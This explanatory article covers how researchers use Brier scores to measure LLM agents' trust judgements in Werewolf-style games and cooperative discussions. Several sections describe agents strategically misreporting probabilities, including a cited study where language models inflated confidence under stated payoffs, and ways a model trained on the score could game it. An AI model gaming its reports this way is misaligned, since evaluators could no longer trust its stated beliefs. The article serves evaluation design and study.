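# Using Brier scores to measure how well agents judge whom to trust in voting and discussion games

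## What does it mean to score one agent's trust in another?

A social deduction game sets a small group of players who know one another's identities against a larger group who each know only their own. The larger group tries to identify the small group by talking and voting, while the small group tries to stay hidden. The best-known example is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow. Werewolf is the same game under another name, and Among Us (2018) is a video game based on the same idea, in which players also move around a map and complete tasks. Researchers now have AI agents play these games. Each agent is a program in which a large language model reads the state of the game as text and chooses what to say and whom to vote for.

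To play well, an agent has to judge whom to believe, and researchers have begun to measure that judgement directly. They ask the agent for the probability that another player is on its side, then compare the answer with that player's real role using the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the agent's probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 if the player is on its side and 0 if not. The method also works in cooperative discussions, where nobody has a hidden role and the agent has to judge whose answer to rely on.

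### One round of Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-player version of Werewolf for language models. Two players are werewolves, and each knows the other is one. The other six form the village: a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers, none of whom knows anyone else's role.

At night the Doctor chooses a player to protect, the Seer chooses a player and learns that player's role, and the werewolves agree on a victim. In the morning a moderator announces who has died and what role they had. The survivors then speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and vote in turn. Whoever gets the most votes leaves the game, and the moderator reveals their role. If there is a tie, nobody leaves. Then the next night begins. The village wins once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win once there are as many werewolves as other players.

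Suppose the Seer finds a werewolf on the first night. If she says so in the morning, the werewolves learn whom to kill next, and the accused player can claim to be the real Seer and accuse her back. Each Villager then hears two incompatible stories and has to decide how much to believe each speaker. A trust measurement is meant to capture this private estimate. From here on, "impostor" means any player secretly on the opposing side, whatever the role is called in a particular game.

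### Why wins and votes are not enough

Counting an agent's wins doesn't reliably show how well it judges others, because wins depend heavily on the rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. Under the standard rules, the Seer could reveal herself at once and the Doctor could then protect her every night, and the village won 73.4% of games. The village won 56.7% after the researchers barred the Doctor from protecting himself or repeating a choice, let ties pass without an elimination, and rotated the order of speaking and voting.

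Citizens can even win a game of Mafia without judging anybody. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) showed in *Mafia* that, when no detective can check identities, the citizens can do no better than eliminate someone at random, because the mafiosi can pose as citizens and follow any cleverer method too until they hold a majority. In this model, each round removes one player by vote and one citizen by murder. A lone mafioso among seven players therefore survives three random votes with probability 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3, or about 0.46, and the citizens win the other 54% of games. With nine players they win 59%, so an agent playing a citizen with no idea whom to trust would win slightly more often in the larger game.

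*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a player may win despite poor decisions because their teammates were strong, and that a werewolf may survive a long time by echoing the villagers and contributing little.

Each vote names a suspect, and some studies check votes against true roles, but Song and colleagues object that players may vote deceptively. The clearest case is a werewolf who votes against a Villager it knows to be innocent. An honest player may also vote against her second suspect because there is no chance of a majority against her first. Even a sincere vote carries little information. A Villager who is 35% sure that a player is a werewolf casts the same vote as one who is 95% sure, and neither vote shows what the voter thinks of the other players.

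*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes "reliability trust", an estimate of how reliable someone or something is, from "decision trust", the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. For example, people in a fire drill would refuse to climb down an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. In a real fire the same people might well use it, although their opinion of the rope has not changed. A vote is decision trust, and it changes with the stakes and with what everyone else is doing. To learn how reliable an agent believes another to be, a researcher has to ask for that estimate directly.

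### Trust as a probability

The *observer* is the agent that judges, and the *target* is the agent it judges. The observer's *trust score* is the probability it gives that the target is on its side or, in a cooperative task, that the target will prove reliable. *Suspicion* is one minus the trust score, provided both refer to the same outcome. A *probe* is a question, separate from any move in the game, that elicits these numbers.

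Scoring trust always requires naming the outcome, because "trust" alone is ambiguous. A Villager can be honest but mistaken, so an observer might reasonably give a probability of 0.95 that he is on the village's side and 0.3 that his accusation is correct. Jøsang likewise writes that trust has a scope, since one may trust a friend to mind a child but not to fix a car.

Treating trust as a probability is much older than language models. Jøsang takes his definition of reliability trust from Diego Gambetta, who in 1988 described it as the subjective probability that another individual will perform an action on which one's own welfare depends. Researchers on multi-agent systems, who study how independent programs or people deal with one another, turned this into arithmetic. In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Jøsang and Ismail count a trader's good outcomes, r, and bad outcomes, s, and take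 the expected probability of good behaviour next time to be

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A trader with no history gets a score of 1/2, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets 8/10, or 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail knew that people can manufacture a good record, and they describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by praising each other. A werewolf who is helpful for two days builds a good record in much the same way.

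Later models track certainty alongside probability. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) does this because one good outcome in two and a hundred in two hundred both suggest a probability of one half, but the second justifies far more confidence. Trust scores in games usually leave certainty out, so an observer who has heard nothing and one who has heard strong evidence on both sides may both answer 0.5 and receive the same score.

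Wang and colleagues also assume that each agent has a fixed type and treats everyone alike, so past dealings are a fair guide to future ones. In Werewolf, however, an impostor treats its partners and its victims differently, and players who meet for a single game have no track record to consult. The idea of checking trust reports against events still applies. In their model, agent A receives agent B's estimate of agent C, later compares it with its own experience of C, and trusts B more or less depending on how well the two match. Scoring trust in a game is similar, except that the researcher makes the comparison and checks each player's trust report against the other player's true role.

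### The Brier score, worked through

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the standard definition for yes-or-no outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over all n predictions,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The score is also *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster does best in expectation by stating the probability it really believes; the proof comes in the next section.

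Take an observer with five targets, one of whom is an impostor. Let p be suspicion and let y be 1 for the impostor. The observer gives the impostor 0.6 and each of the other four 0.1. For the impostor the error is 0.4, which squares to 0.16. Each honest player adds an error of 0.1, which squares to 0.01. The Brier score is

(0.16 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.04.

Because errors are squared, a confident false accusation scores much worse than an uncertain answer. An observer who gives all five players a suspicion of 0.5 scores 0.25, whoever the impostor is. One who knows only that there is one impostor among the five, and gives each player 0.2, scores 0.16. One who is certain of the wrong player gives an honest player 1 and everyone else, including the impostor, 0. This observer makes two errors of size 1 and scores 0.4.

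It makes no difference whether the observer reports trust or suspicion. Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocialGrid*, a benchmark modelled on Among Us, collect trust scores T, subtract them from one, and compare the result with a role coded 1 for impostors. They could equally have left T alone and coded honest players as 1, because

((1 − T) − y)² = (T − (1 − y))².

The two errors differ only in sign, and squaring removes the sign. In the example, trust of 0.4 in the impostor misses its outcome of 0 by 0.4, and trust of 0.9 in each of the four honest players misses its outcome of 1 by 0.1, so the score is again 0.04. The forecasts and outcomes must use the same coding, though. Scoring these trust values against outcomes that code the impostor as 1 and honest players as 0 would give (0.36 + 4 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.72, which would make a good observer look very poor.

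The Brier score also has two versions that are easy to confuse. All scores here use the one-sided version, which runs from 0 to 1. The version for several classes adds up the squared error for every class, so with two classes it counts each error twice. It runs from 0 to 2, the range that *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists, and would give 0.08 in the example.

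### Calibration and discrimination

A trust score can be good in two different ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an observer is well calibrated, about 70% of the targets it gives suspicion 0.7 turn out to be impostors. *Discrimination* is how well the numbers separate impostors from honest players, regardless of how high or low the numbers are overall.

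Suppose every game has one impostor among five targets.

- An observer who always says 0.2 for everybody is perfectly calibrated, since exactly a fifth of its targets are impostors. It cannot tell any of them apart.
- An observer who always gives the impostor 0.45 and everyone else 0.40 separates them perfectly. Its calibration is terrible, since every target at 0.45 is an impostor and no target at 0.40 is.

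The second observer scores (0.3025 + 4 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.1885, which is worse than the first observer's 0.16, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could use the second observer to catch every impostor in every game.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out the standard way of taking the score apart:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the forecast that gives every case the overall frequency, here 0.16. Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if each stated probability were replaced with the actual frequency in the cases where it was stated. Discrimination is how much lower the score of those corrected probabilities is than the uncertainty term. The table applies this breakdown to the two observers above and to the observer from the worked example, assuming that the observer in the worked example gives the same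 answers in every game.

| Suspicion of the impostor | Suspicion of each honest player | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.1885 | 0.16 | 0.1885 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In the last row, an observer who always answered 0.6 for one kind of player and 0.1 for the other would separate the players perfectly, and its remaining error would come entirely from underconfidence. We can't see this from a single round, because calibration depends on frequencies over many answers.

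Many papers nonetheless call the Brier score a measure of calibration. Shindo and colleagues describe theirs as measuring the "calibration of trust beliefs". *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the score among the most influential calibration metrics, although it adds in the same passage that the score also reflects accuracy. Hoessly lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration among the common misconceptions, and one of his simulations shows why. He took true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and altered perfect forecasts in two ways, either adding 0.1 to all of them or moving each up or down by 0.1 at random. The median Brier score was 0.176 both times, against 0.166 for the perfect forecasts. The first set of forecasts is miscalibrated because every number is too high, but the second is calibrated except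 near the ends of the scale. Of the cases it puts at 0.6, half have a true probability of 0.5 and half of 0.7, which average to 0.6, so its error is that it gives the same forecast to cases with different probabilities. In a game, the first set corresponds to an observer who is slightly too suspicious of everyone, and the second to an observer who is right on average but misjudges individuals.

Calibration alone is no safer a measure. Resin re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that replaces each probability with the observed frequency among similar ones. On a standard image set, the method cut average miscalibration to a seventh of its original level, but it lost so much discrimination that the Brier score more than doubled and the error rate rose from about 5% to 11%.

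### Trust in others and confidence in oneself

Resin's classifiers give a confidence for their own labels, and most calibration research on language models similarly measures whether answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Trust is the probability an agent assigns to another agent's answer being correct. Suppose two agents discuss a quiz question and give different answers. One agent may put 0.7 on its own answer and 0.2 on its partner's, leaving 0.1 for both being wrong. The 0.7 is confidence and the 0.2 is trust, so a researcher has to score the 0.7 against whether the agent's own answer is correct and the 0.2 against whether its partner's is.

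An agent could score well on confidence in its answers and badly on trust in other agents. Confidence in an answer can draw on whatever the agent knows about the question. Trust also depends on judging someone else by what they say and do, and in Werewolf that person may be trying to mislead the agent. A model's good record on quiz confidence is therefore weak evidence about how it would judge two players who both claim to be the Seer.

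## Why does the Brier score reward an honest probability, and when does it stop doing so?

Suppose a villager in Werewolf believes there is a 60% chance that another player is a werewolf, and a researcher asks her for a probability to score. If she only wants to minimize her expected Brier score, she should answer 0.6. A few lines of algebra prove this and show how much any other answer would raise her expected score.

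### The proof

Let q be the probability the observer believes and p the one she states. She thinks the target is an impostor with probability q, in which case her error is 1 − p. Otherwise the target is honest and her error is p. Her expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Multiplying out gives p² − 2pq + q. Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

When she answers, she can choose p but not q, so she can't affect the second term. The first term is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only best one.

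An agent that believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and reports 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Reporting 0.95 adds 0.35², or 0.1225, while reporting 0.65 adds only 0.0025. Because small exaggerations worsen the expected score so little, even a small benefit outside the score can give the agent a reason to exaggerate.

The proof also holds when scores are averaged over several targets. The expected average is the average of the expected scores, so the observer does best by reporting an honest probability for each target. This is true even when the targets' roles depend on one another, as they do when everyone knows there is exactly one impostor.

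In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score with this property. He complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather, and so turned to "hedging" or "playing the system". In his example, it rains on three occasions out of ten. On the one-sided scale, which halves his figures, a forecaster who says 0.3 every time scores 0.21, and one who says 0.2 every time scores 0.22. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the gap between 0.2 and the observed frequency. A forecaster who says 0 every time is right on seven occasions and scores 0.30.

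### Why squared error in particular

Many other scores are strictly proper too. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised them in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Leonard Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extended McCarthy's characterisation to forecasts of any kind.

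For yes-or-no outcomes, a graph shows why the honest report has the best expected score. An honest observer's expected score, q(1 − q), plotted against her belief q, forms an arch with height 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The expected score of a fixed report p is a straight line that touches the arch at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. Lower scores are better, so an observer whose belief differs from p expects to do better by reporting her own belief. Every arch without straight stretches produces a strictly proper score in the same way.

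A result of Savage's, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, helps to explain the choice of squared error. Suppose that stating 0.9 while believing 0.6 adds as much to the expected penalty as stating 0.6 while believing 0.9, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities. Then the added penalty must be a multiple of (p − q)², where p is the probability believed and q is the probability stated.

The other result, due to Schervish, connects the score to decisions. Suppose removing an honest player carries a loss of c and sparing an impostor carries a loss of 1 − c. A villager should vote against a target when her suspicion is above c. If she votes by her stated suspicion p, her average loss over c from 0 to 1 is p²/2 when the target is honest and (1 − p)²/2 when the target is an impostor. Both are half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore suits a researcher who doesn't know how cautious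 the voters will be and wants to give every threshold equal weight.

### Absolute error and the logarithmic score

Absolute error, the plain distance between p and the outcome, looks like a more natural measure, but it rewards rounding. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which is a straight line in p, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. An observer who believes anything above 0.5 should say 1, and one who believes anything below 0.5 should say 0. In a game with one impostor among five targets, an observer with no evidence would do best to declare everybody innocent. She would expect an absolute error of 0.2, against 0.32 for honestly saying 0.2 about each of them. Gneiting and Raftery give the equivalent linear score as an example of a rule that is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

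The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it has no upper limit. An observer who gives an honest player a suspicion of 0.99 receives a penalty of 4.6. A suspicion of 0.999 raises the penalty to 6.9, and a suspicion of 1 makes it infinite. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.98, 0.998 and 1.

The table gives the expected penalty for an observer who believes 0.6. Lower is better in every column.

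| Stated suspicion | Brier score | Absolute error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.48 | 0.673 |
| 0.95 | 0.3625 | 0.41 | 1.229 |
| 1.00 | 0.4000 | 0.40 | infinite |

With the logarithmic score, a single mistake made with complete certainty makes an agent's average infinite, even over hundreds of games. Researchers can prevent this by replacing 0 and 1 with, say, 0.01 and 0.99, but the result then depends partly on the limits they choose. The Brier score doesn't need this adjustment, but it hardly distinguishes an observer who gave an actual impostor a 1 in 100 chance of being one from an observer who gave a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithmic score is better where that difference matters.

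A scoring rule that checks only whether the observer favored the right answer is proper but not strictly proper. An honest report has an expected score at least as high as any other, but reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score, so the observer has no reason to report the probability it believes over another on the same side of 0.5.

### What propriety does for an evaluator

The proof assumes an observer who wants a low score, but a language model that answers a probe usually gains nothing from its score. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to compare five ways of organising agents that all ran on the same model. The paper left training aside and treated the agents as forecasters with fixed behaviour, so it used the Brier score only to compare the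 five arrangements.

Propriety still matters in such a study, because it makes the comparison fair. Take all the cases in which an agent states p, and let f be the share of them in which the target is an impostor. The agent's average score over these cases is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the earlier formula with a frequency in place of a belief. On the same cases, an agent whose numbers are closer to the frequencies gets the better Brier score, whatever the agent wants and whether or not it has beliefs. Absolute error can reverse the order. If 60% of the targets are impostors, an agent that always says 1 has an average error of 0.40, which is better than the 0.48 of an agent that always says 0.6.

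For the same reason, propriety alone can't show that an agent's answers are sincere. Savage discussed the practical side of this in the last section of his 1971 article, which Sono (2006) quotes at length in a Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Savage hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough to make experts report carefully, but he assumed that the expert knows what a personal probability is and understands that honesty serves her interest. If the payments are large, an expert may misstate her probabilities to limit her losses, because people don't value money in proportion to its amount.

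### When a report can move the vote

Now suppose the villager announces her suspicion to the whole table before the vote. She believes the probability is 0.6 but says 0.95, which worsens her expected Brier score by 0.1225. If she values a win at one point and subtracts the Brier penalty without rescaling it, lying benefits her whenever it raises her side's chance of winning by more than 12.25 percentage points. If she cares only about winning, any increase is enough.

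Giving the Brier score more weight doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that report confidence in their own contributions to a coordinator, which then selects the most confident ones. They prove that an agent benefits from exaggerating by d whenever the benefit of selection exceeds ηd², where η is the weight on the Brier score. Because selection is all or nothing and the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero, an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating a little, however large η is. In Werewolf, a villager whose honest probability is 0.60, and who needs to say only 0.65 to tip a close vote, loses 0.0025 in expected Brier score.

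Zhou and colleagues also tested whether language models respond to such incentives. Six agents, running on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, each put forward material for 200 web-search queries, and the coordinator selected two agents per query. The researchers held each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model to report again under different stated payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier penalty on a matching scale cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The models changed their reports because of a payoff described in the prompt, so it is risky to assume that an agent in a game will report its real estimate when the report affects the result.

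Listeners may learn to discount such announcements, and speakers may then exaggerate more to compensate. Savage, quoted by Sono, warns that an expert who suspects her client of adjusting her judgements may end up with him "on the escalator to perdition". He also notes that experts want to appear worthy as well as be worthy. A villager who honestly says she is 50% suspicious of everyone may look evasive and attract votes, so she has a reason to sound more certain than she is.

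### When votes decide which reports count

A researcher might score suspicion only for the players the village removes, because the moderator reveals their roles. An observer's reported probabilities then help decide which of those probabilities are scored. Suppose an observer thinks Ann is guilty with probability 0.6 and Ben with probability 0.1, and the village removes whichever of the two she reports as more suspicious. If she reports honestly, the village removes Ann and her expected score is 0.24. If she instead reports 0 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben, the village removes Ben and her expected score falls to 0.09. Since lower Brier scores are better, she gains by lying, and the village removes a player who is probably innocent.

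Savage saw the same difficulty in oil prospecting. If a company follows a geologist's advice not to drill, it never finds out whether the well would have produced oil. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a numerical example in which an expert's reward is the amount by which she improves an existing forecast's score. The forecast gives solar power a 2/3 chance of profit and wind power 2/5. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she left the wind forecast unchanged. If she falsely says that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. That figure counts both outcomes; on the one-sided scale it is 1/9, the square of the gap between 2/3 and 1/3.

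This is easy to fix in a game, because the researcher knows every role and can score every target, including the survivors. The observer's expected average over Ann and Ben is then 0.165 if she is honest and 0.345 if she lies, since denying her suspicion of Ann now adds 0.36 to her expected score for Ann.

A different score is needed when only the chosen option can be checked, as when a group submits one answer and never learns whether the others were right. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, work out which scores are proper in this situation. They build on Othman and Sandholm, who showed that no score is strictly proper if the reports determine the decision with no element of chance. If every option has some chance of being chosen, the researcher can divide the chosen option's score by the chance it had. The score of an option with a one-in-ten chance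 is then multiplied by ten whenever that option is chosen, so in expectation every report counts equally. But Chen and colleagues point out that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option it believes to be worse. In Werewolf, the village would occasionally have to remove a player whom everybody trusts.

Othman and Sandholm found a weaker solution that works without chance. Applied to Ann and Ben, it amounts to giving the observer one point if the removed player is an impostor and then subtracting her Brier penalty for that player. An honest report about the removed player has an expected value of

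q − q(1 − q) = q².

That is 0.36 if Ann goes and 0.01 if Ben does, so the observer now wants the village to remove the player she really suspects more. She has no strict incentive to be accurate about Ben, as long as she rates him below Ann. The rule resembles Savage's suggestion that an oil company give its geologist a small share of its profits and losses. It works for a single adviser, but Othman and Sandholm showed that it doesn't extend to a market where several experts report and the decision-maker takes the highest-rated option.

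### When a report changes the outcome itself

In a cooperative discussion, a report may change the outcome it forecasts, whereas a player's role stays the same whatever anyone says about it. Suppose an agent must announce the probability that its partner's final answer will be correct. If it announces 0.6, the partner carries on and is right 60% of the time. If it announces 0.1, the partner abandons a good line of reasoning and is right 10% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier score is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the agent gets a better (lower) score by making its partner wrong more often.

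Chen and Kash describe work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on a related problem, in which people can influence the event they bet on. For example, employees who forecast a product's launch date may be able to delay the launch. Shi and colleagues derived scores that give forecasters no incentive to take such harmful actions. In a discussion experiment, a researcher can avoid the problem by recording the partner's answer before asking for the trust score, and scoring the trust against that answer.

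### Contests and skill scores

The Brier score is proper, meaning that an honest probability gives an agent its best expected score, but an agent that wants to finish first in a contest can do better by misreporting. Suppose ten observers each believe there is a 0.6 probability that a target is an impostor, and the lowest score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If they all say 0.6, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one says 0.61, she beats the other nine whenever the target is an impostor, so her chance rises to 60%, while her expected score worsens by only 0.0001. If the other nine all say 1, she can win 40% of the time by saying anything lower, because she beats them whenever the target is honest.

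Luck evens out over many targets, but an observer who is behind near the end still does better by gambling. Contests may also reward misleading others. Chen and colleagues describe prediction markets in which each trader is paid for how much their forecast improves on the previous one. A trader can therefore profit by publishing a false forecast, waiting for others to follow it and then correcting them.

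The Brier skill score divides an agent's Brier score by that of a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This is because the reference forecast's score can depend on how the events turn out. If every game has one impostor among five targets, the base-rate forecast always scores 0.16, and the skill score stays proper because dividing by a constant doesn't change which report is best. When the reference score does vary, the gain from misreporting disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows, as Murphy showed in 1973.

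### Impostors

Werewolves know who the other werewolves are, so their only honest suspicions are 0 and 1. If they answer a probe truthfully, they get a perfect score of 0, which doesn't measure their judgement. If they answer in character, they score badly on purpose.

Averaging the impostors' scores with the villagers' distorts the result whether the impostors tell the truth or lie. Suppose a game has six villagers, who each score 0.20, and two werewolves. If the werewolves tell the truth, they each score 0, and the average over all eight players is 0.15. If each werewolf instead gives its partner a suspicion of 0 and the six villagers 0.4 each, each werewolf scores (1 + 6 × 0.16)/7 = 0.28, and the average rises to 0.22, even though the villagers judged equally well in both games. A researcher who wants to measure judgement should therefore leave the impostors out or report their scores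 separately.

### Cutting the link between report and decision

The easiest way to stop villagers from misreporting is to ask them privately. A report that no other player sees can't change the vote, so an agent that treats the question as private has nothing to gain by exaggerating. Savage made the equivalent point that any proper score can be used to pay the geologist if the decision to drill doesn't depend on her opinion. Asking an observer who has no vote helps only if the voters don't hear the answer, since an answer they hear can still change the result.

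Another option is to let agents state their confidence openly but ignore it in the decision. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) combines the views of several language models by counting which answers each one proposed, challenged or conceded to. It weights each model by its past reliability, estimated from about 25 questions with known answers. Shuffling the models' stated confidence across 4,500 discussions changed none of the final probabilities.

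An agent gains nothing by inflating a number under this method, but it can still mislead the group through the answers it supports. The method handles a persistently wrong agent by counting its support for an answer as evidence against that answer. It fails against an agent that behaves well while its reliability is being estimated and turns hostile later.

### Paying for the influence a report has

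When a coordinator needs the reports to decide, it has to deal directly with any incentive to misreport. Chen and colleagues describe a solution by Boutilier for experts who care which decision the coordinator makes. The coordinator offsets whatever the expert gains or loses through the decision. Once she is indifferent to the decision, a strictly proper score gives her a reason to be honest.

Zhou and colleagues build on this in a method they call audited pivot scoring. As in Boutilier's scheme, the coordinator takes back the benefit an agent receives from selection. It then credits the agent with the real value of its contribution, charges it for the value the other agents lose because of its presence, and adds a reward based on the Brier score.

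Suppose two agents compete for one place. The first believes its contribution has a 0.5 chance of being useful, and the second reports 0.6. If the first agent honestly reports 0.5, the second gets the place and the first pays nothing. If the first agent reports 0.7 instead, it gets the place and an expected credit of 0.5, but it pays 0.6 for displacing the second. It therefore loses 0.1, plus the 0.04η from the Brier score that it would lose under compensation alone.

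Checking every contribution may be expensive, so the coordinator audits a random sample and scales up the credits to match. If it audits one contribution in ten, each audited credit counts ten times. This leaves the expected payment unchanged but makes individual payments vary more. In the two tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, auditing at this rate multiplied the variance by about 15 in one and 30 in the other, and more than half of the rounds had no audited contributions.

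The researchers then gave the models a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report and let them choose. Under an ordinary Brier penalty, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, up from 51.6% without the tool, probably because the tool made the profitable lie easier to find. Only 2.1% crossed under compensation and 0.8% under audited pivot scoring. However, compensation, the simpler scheme, more often reproduced the selection implied by the agents' initial beliefs, doing so on 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% for pivot scoring. The main advantage of pivot scoring appeared when agents estimated their payoffs imprecisely. With moderate noise in simulated choices, it reduced the rate of selection-changing mistakes from 18.6% to 11.2%.

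Werewolf violates several conditions this method requires. The coordinator must know exactly what selection is worth to each agent and be able to take that value back, but the value of swinging a vote depends on the rest of the game. Zhou and colleagues also do not deal with collusion, and werewolves are partners from the start. Private questions about every target are a simpler way to measure trust in such games and need fewer assumptions.

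### Using the score as a training reward

Propriety becomes a real incentive if developers train a model to lower its Brier score, because the score then shapes the model's behaviour directly. Gneiting and Raftery describe the statistical version, in which a researcher fits a model by choosing the parameters with the best average score. With enough data, the estimates approach the true parameters. Rewarding private reports about every target should likewise push a model's reported probabilities towards the frequencies that its evidence supports. Savage similarly thought that people who practised often with proper scores would learn to reach their own probabilities faster and more accurately.

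Training also makes every flaw in the scoring matter more, because the model can learn to exploit it. If the reward combines wins with the accuracy of public reports, the model can learn to exaggerate when a vote is close. If the score counts only removed players, the model can learn to steer the village towards voting out players who are obviously innocent, as in the example of Ann and Ben. Rewarding a werewolf for accurate public reports would teach it to betray its partner.

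The term q(1 − q) is no longer fixed either, because a model trained on whole games can influence how much it knows when it is asked for a probability. It might learn the useful skill of asking questions that force two players into conflicting claims. If the probes come at the end of each round, it might also learn to delay the hard cases until a vote has revealed the answer. Scoring reports at fixed points, before the next role is revealed, removes that opportunity.

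A better Brier score may not lead to better decisions, even when agents report honestly. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, agents revised their confidence through discussion before any strategic reporting took place. Their Brier score improved from 0.414 to 0.198. Yet when the coordinator selected contributions by the revised confidence, the quality of the search results fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale where 1 is best.

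## How are trust probabilities obtained from agents during a game?

If a researcher asks for trust probabilities in private, agents can't use them to sway the vote. The researcher still has to choose what to ask, whom to ask, and when, and whether the agent sees its own answer again. Each choice can change an agent's Brier score even if the agent's judgement stays the same.

### What to ask

The most direct method is to ask agents for a number between 0 and 1. In SocialGrid, Shindo and colleagues tell agents that a trust score of 0 means a player is definitely an impostor, 1 definitely a crewmate, and 0.5 uncertainty. By default, two of the seven players are impostors, so a crewmate with no evidence should give each of the other six a trust score of 2/3, for a Brier score of 0.222. If it follows the instruction and answers 0.5 instead, its Brier score is 0.25, which is about 0.03 worse solely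 because of the question's wording.

A fuller format gives a probability for every role a player might have. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for nine-player Werewolf. When a player claims to be the Seer, the probability that she is the Seer and the probability that she is a werewolf pretending to be one may both rise. A single trust score can't show both changes, but a researcher can calculate that score from the full distribution as one minus the probability of "werewolf". In this paper, the probabilities come from a separate program rather than from asking the language model. The program updates them after claims, votes and deaths, using hand-written weights for each kind of evidence and for the credibility of its source. A Brier score for these probabilities would therefore measure how well the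 program judges players.

Other studies use rating scales. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Werewolf players rate one another's reliability from 1 to 10. Computing a Brier score requires converting each rating to a probability, and the result depends on the conversion method. For example, dividing a rating of 2 by 10 gives 0.20, while rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1 gives 0.11.

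*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-level scale from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). If the levels are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, +2 becomes a 0.83 probability that the player is a wolf. But if only 60% of the players rated +2 in other games were wolves, 0.60 would be a better estimate. For a village-side player rated +2, the squared error is 0.69 under the first mapping and 0.36 under the second. Using observed frequencies also corrects most of the miscalibration that the Brier score would otherwise penalise, so the score mainly reflects discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate wolves from villagers.

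Rankings contain even less information, since the top suspect of five might have a suspicion of 0.21 or 0.99. Suppose an observer correctly ranks the only impostor first, and a researcher converts the five ranks into suspicions of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The Brier score is 0.175, which is worse than the 0.16 for giving everybody 0.2. All of this error comes from the conversion. Without converting the ranks, a researcher can still report how often impostors rank above honest players, but that measures discrimination and can't be compared with a Brier score.

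### Whom to ask

Impostors already know who is on which side, so most studies focus on the villagers or analyse the two sides separately. In Li and colleagues' games, all players rate one another, so a researcher who wanted to score the ratings would first have to exclude those given by the werewolves.

Trust probabilities can also come from a model that isn't playing. Yang and colleagues stored 200 finished games and showed each model the history that a surviving villager would have seen, so all 40 model configurations they tested judged the same evidence. In a live game, a model that asks good questions gets better evidence than one that doesn't. Stored games therefore compare more fairly how models interpret a conversation, but they don't test how well models can steer it.

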